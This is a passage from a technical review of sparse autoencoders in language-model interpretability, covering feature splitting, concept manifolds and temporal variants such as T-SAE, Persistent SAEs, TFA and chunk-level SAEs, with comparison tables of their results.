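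## Criticisms of sparse autoencoders and rival ways to model time

Feature splitting is one of the older complaints about SAEs. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a latent that covered one concept is often replaced by several latents for narrower versions of it. A latent for weather might split into one for cold and one for heat, which makes it unclear which dictionary matches the model's own concepts. Lubana and colleagues connect this complaint to their argument with a second proposition, 4.2, about the shape of the activations.

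Suppose the activations near some point lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions, and the SAE uses K latents for each activation. If K is smaller than m and the reconstruction error is low, then some neighbourhood of the point contains two activations that use different sets of latents. If all the activations in the neighbourhood used the same K latents, their reconstructions would be sums of the same K directions and would lie in a flat space of K dimensions. That space would miss part of the m-dimensional surface, so the error could not be low.

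If data lie on the two-dimensional surface of a sphere of radius 1, an SAE that uses one latent per input (K = 1) can only reconstruct points along a single ray from the centre with each latent. At an angle θ from that ray, the squared error is at least sin²θ. If the permitted squared error is 0.1, one latent can cover a circular patch extending about 18 degrees from its centre. That is 2.6% of the sphere, so covering it takes at least 39 latents. Reducing the permitted error to 0.01 raises the minimum to 399. A larger dictionary would therefore keep dividing the sphere into smaller patches without finding any new concept, which is what feature splitting looks like.

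The main text states the proposition for K ≤ m, but the proof in the appendix needs K < m. When K = m = 2, two latents can reconstruct a whole region of a flat plane without switching. On the sphere they would have to switch, because its surface curves into a third dimension. The proposition therefore holds at K = m for some curved surfaces but not in general.

The proposition does not mention time. The paper connects it to time by claiming that context adds dimensions until m, the number of dimensions around a single activation, exceeds K, but it gives little evidence for this. It measures effective rank across many texts, which can rise while m stays the same. An effective rank of about 100 is also lower than the 160 to 260 latents per token that the paper's BatchTopK SAE uses on web text. Effective rank gives little weight to weak directions, so m could still exceed K, but the published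 measurements do not establish this.

### Time, geometry and usefulness

Proposition 4.2 would apply equally to shuffled tokens. It is part of a geometric criticism of SAEs, which a temporal prior can only partly address.

A temporal prior directly answers the criticism that SAEs make wrong assumptions about their data. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call on designers to start from how the model arranges its concepts, and TFA does this for token order.

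Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from May 2026, criticises SAEs on geometric grounds. It accompanies *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a paper by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, including Lubana and Rager (2026). The researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week lie along curves and curved surfaces. Moving an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

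An SAE can represent a curve in two clean ways. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains the curve and act as its coordinates, or each latent can respond to one stretch of the curve. On synthetic shapes, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that the group solution worked best at about four active latents per activation. In real language models they found a mixture they call dilution, in which many latents cover overlapping stretches of different lengths. On the temperature curve, for example, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, but neither latent alone shows that they are ends of the same scale. They propose looking for groups of latents whose activity is statistically related and interpreting each group as a whole.

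They also think this geometry explains several earlier problems with SAEs. Two training runs may divide the same curve differently and so learn different dictionaries, and steering with one latent may push an activation off the curve. This is plausible, but SAEs that had learned poor directions would have the same problems.

A temporal prior can help when the position on the curve changes over the course of a text. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a conversation that goes through the days of the week in order. TFA's predictive code has no limit on the number of active latents, so Proposition 4.2 does not constrain it. But the temperature curve appears when researchers compare separate texts that mention different temperatures. The tokens before "cold" in one text contain no information about where "hot" lies in another, so a prior over token order is little help here.

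The most damaging criticism is that SAEs do poorly on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on SAE latents and tried them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards). The SAE classifiers did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

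SAEs did help the DeepMind team quickly find misleading correlations in its dataset. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched SAEs with simpler methods on that task too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising SAE results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong baseline.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks questioned whether such tests are fair, since even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that losing narrowly to the probe would have been acceptable, but the wide gap suggested the SAEs had missed the concept.

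Later evidence is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known true features in a synthetic test. But Bhalla, Fel and colleagues point to successes such as using SAEs to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

Harmful intent is usually a property of a whole prompt, so latents that stay active across tokens might detect it better than latents tied to single words. This would at most narrow the gap between SAEs and linear probes, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, and no assumption about time gives an SAE that advantage.

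### Time in the loss or in the code

T-SAE changes only the training loss. Its encoder still reads one activation at a time, but Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the latents for high-level content and train them to be similar at neighbouring tokens. For the high-level code gₜ, the main part of the added loss is

−log [ exp s(gₜ, gₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(gₜ, gₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ],

where s is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all the texts in a training batch. The code should resemble that of the previous token in its own text more than those from other texts. The comparison with other texts stops the SAE from using one constant code everywhere. With two texts, a constant code would have a loss of 0.69, while codes that were identical within a text and perpendicular across texts would have a loss of 0.31.

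On Gemma-2-2B, T-SAE explains 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE. Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness by the largest jumps in each latent, so lower scores mean smoother latents. T-SAE's high-level latents score 0.10 and its other latents 0.15, but its full code scores 0.13, the same as BatchTopK. T-SAE therefore mostly sorts latents into slow and fast groups without making the code as a whole smoother.

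Classifiers trained on T-SAE codes were better at identifying both the topic of an exam question and the question a token came from. The second result follows partly from the loss, which rewards telling texts apart. When the researchers replaced this loss with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring codes, topic accuracy on a small model, Pythia-160M, fell by about 7 points, so smoothness alone was apparently not enough to match the original accuracy.

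Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object to deciding in advance which latents should be slow. In the T-SAE they trained on Pythia-160M, the high-level group was rougher than the rest (0.18 versus 0.11), the reverse of the original result. On Gemma, the high-level group was smoother, as intended.

They first checked whether the latents of ordinary SAEs already have a timescale. They measured how much of the increase along a latent's dictionary direction remained in later activations after the latent became active, with a score of 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. The score fell more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents, and the rate differed widely between latents. Earlier latent values also helped to reconstruct later activations, but only when they came from the same document. These results support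 the complaint that SAEs leave temporal structure unmodelled, but they also show that the directions ordinary SAEs learn carry lasting information.

A Persistent SAE gives each latent j a memory h and learns how quickly it fades:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ.

Here a is the sparse value that the encoder computes from the current activation, and λ is a number between 0 and 0.999, learned separately for each latent. The decoder reconstructs the activation from h. If a latent has a value of 1 at one token and 0 afterwards, then with λ = 0.9 its memory takes the values 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, halving about every seven tokens. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009.

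Most of the learned memories are very short. On Pythia-160M, the median λ is about 0.13, and 95% of latents have a λ below about 0.45, so less than half of their memory reaches the next token. The highest λ among the paper's examples of slow latents in Gemma is 0.918, which halves the memory in about eight tokens. Such a latent can follow a topic for hundreds of tokens only if it keeps reactivating, so the language model's activations must still contain the topic.

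TFA's own tests don't include a running average of ordinary SAE codes as a baseline, but Luo and colleagues test something close to it in an appendix. They joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to predict the subject at each token. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Code (Gemma-2-2B) | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of latents | Subject score, all latents |
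|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random latents | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest latents first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The Persistent SAE reconstructs activations far better than the averaged codes do, and it concentrates information about the exam subject in a few latents that a person could inspect. But when the classifier can use every latent, averaging the ordinary codes gives the best score in the table. Ordinary SAE codes evidently already contain much of the slowly changing information, and a user can recover it without training a new dictionary. This may not hold for the story events in TFA's tests, since an exam subject is probably easier to track than a plot.

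### Reading more than one token

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that represents several activations with one sparse code. *Crosscoding Through Time* introduces temporal crosscoders, which apply this to activations from several positions in a text. One latent can then represent a pattern that no single token contains.

The same work introduces TempBench, a set of synthetic and real tasks for testing temporal structure. Temporal crosscoders did best in both synthetic settings and on two of the four real tasks, more than any other design. They detected backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. The abstract mentions rival "temporal architectures" but does not name TFA, so these results are not evidence for or against it.

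*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) questions whether an SAE should reconstruct individual tokens. An SAE can use only a limited number of latents at each token, and some of them go to wording and formatting, which leaves fewer for meaning. A latent for backtracking may respond to the word "wait", even though "Please wait by the entrance" involves no backtracking and a plan can change without that word. The paper's chunk-level SAEs instead average the activations over 32 to 512 tokens and give each chunk one sparse code.

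There are three versions. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk's own average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. Cross-Chunk comes closer to real prediction than TFA, because the language model processes the two chunks separately and the code cannot use the chunk it has to predict, whereas TFA uses the current token to choose its attention weights. Cross-Chunk is still not a forecast in the usual sense, because it is also trained to predict the earlier chunk from the later one.

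Wang and colleagues compared these designs with BatchTopK and T-SAE, but not TFA, on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. About 35% of randomly sampled Mean-Chunk latents represented a high-level concept, compared with 17% for BatchTopK. With cue words such as "wait" removed, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of backtracking passages, while both token-level methods detected under 5%. T-SAE was best at detecting reasoning in the original passages.

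In another test, each method had to find the other chunk from the same document among many candidates. Cross-Chunk ranked it in the top five 77% of the time and T-SAE 64%. This task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, so the backtracking result is better evidence of a general advantage. All three versions lose precision about position, because one code for 128 tokens cannot show at which token a concept appeared. The boundaries between events that TFA is meant to reveal could also fall inside a chunk.

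### TFA against its rivals

Luo and colleagues also trained TFA themselves, with the same dictionary size and number of training tokens as the other methods. The interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where that latent is active.

| Method | Variance explained: Pythia | Variance explained: Gemma | Interpretability: Pythia | Interpretability: Gemma | Parameters: Gemma |
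|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 75.5 million |
| T-SAE | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 75.5 million |
| Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 75.5 million |
| TFA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1,112 million |

TFA does worst in every column. But Luo and colleagues left it out of their main evaluation because it reconstructs from a dense code plus a sparse one, which in their view makes the standard SAE metrics not directly comparable. Lubana and colleagues did little tuning and call their design "just an example" that they expect others to improve.

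A Persistent SAE needs only about 16,000 parameters beyond those of an ordinary SAE, one for each latent. TFA's attention layer adds about 1.07 billion, as many as four square matrices with 16,384 rows and columns would contain. Most of this difference is probably avoidable, because narrower matrices worked about as well in the preprint. Four with an inner width of 256, for example, would have about 17 million parameters in total.

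The reconstruction result is harder to dismiss. In the original paper, TFA matched a BatchTopK SAE on web text. Luo and colleagues used the same layer of Gemma but allowed only about 20 active latents per token in the sparse code, roughly a tenth of the original number. TFA's novel code supplies most of the variance explained, so a tight limit should hurt its reconstruction, but the BatchTopK SAE had the same limit and its reconstruction suffered much less. TFA could in principle predict zero everywhere and work as an SAE.

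One possible reason for the shortfall is that TFA uses the same matrix to encode and decode, while the parameter counts imply that the other methods use a separate matrix for each. Another is the unstable competition between TFA's two codes during training. Either could perhaps be fixed, but someone would have to show that a revised TFA matches the other methods at this level of sparsity.

Luo and colleagues also limited each decoder to the 20 largest entries of its code. With this limit, TFA explained 29% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 69% for the Persistent SAE. This result is weak evidence about TFA's quality, because TFA's full code has about 3,700 non-zero entries per token and wasn't designed to work with 20.

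The interpretability columns favour TFA's rivals in a less obvious way, because the table gives T-SAE and the Persistent SAE the best of three scores (all latents, the slow group and the fast group), while TFA gets one score for its whole novel code. Even across all latents, the Persistent SAE scores 0.86 on Pythia and 0.85 on Gemma, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 for TFA, so TFA's novel codes do seem harder to describe than ordinary SAE latents. Readers could not have learned this from the four readable feature cards in the TFA paper.

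Luo and colleagues also compared TFA's predictive code with the slow latents of the Persistent SAE. They joined sentences on four subjects into a single sequence and measured how similar the codes were within and between subjects. They report that the slow latents separated the subjects more clearly. However, this was only one sequence, and averaging could explain much of the result, as in TFA's story tests. Before averaging, the slow latents had a mean similarity of 0.17 within subjects and 0.14 between them. Averaging increased that gap from 0.03 to 0.57.
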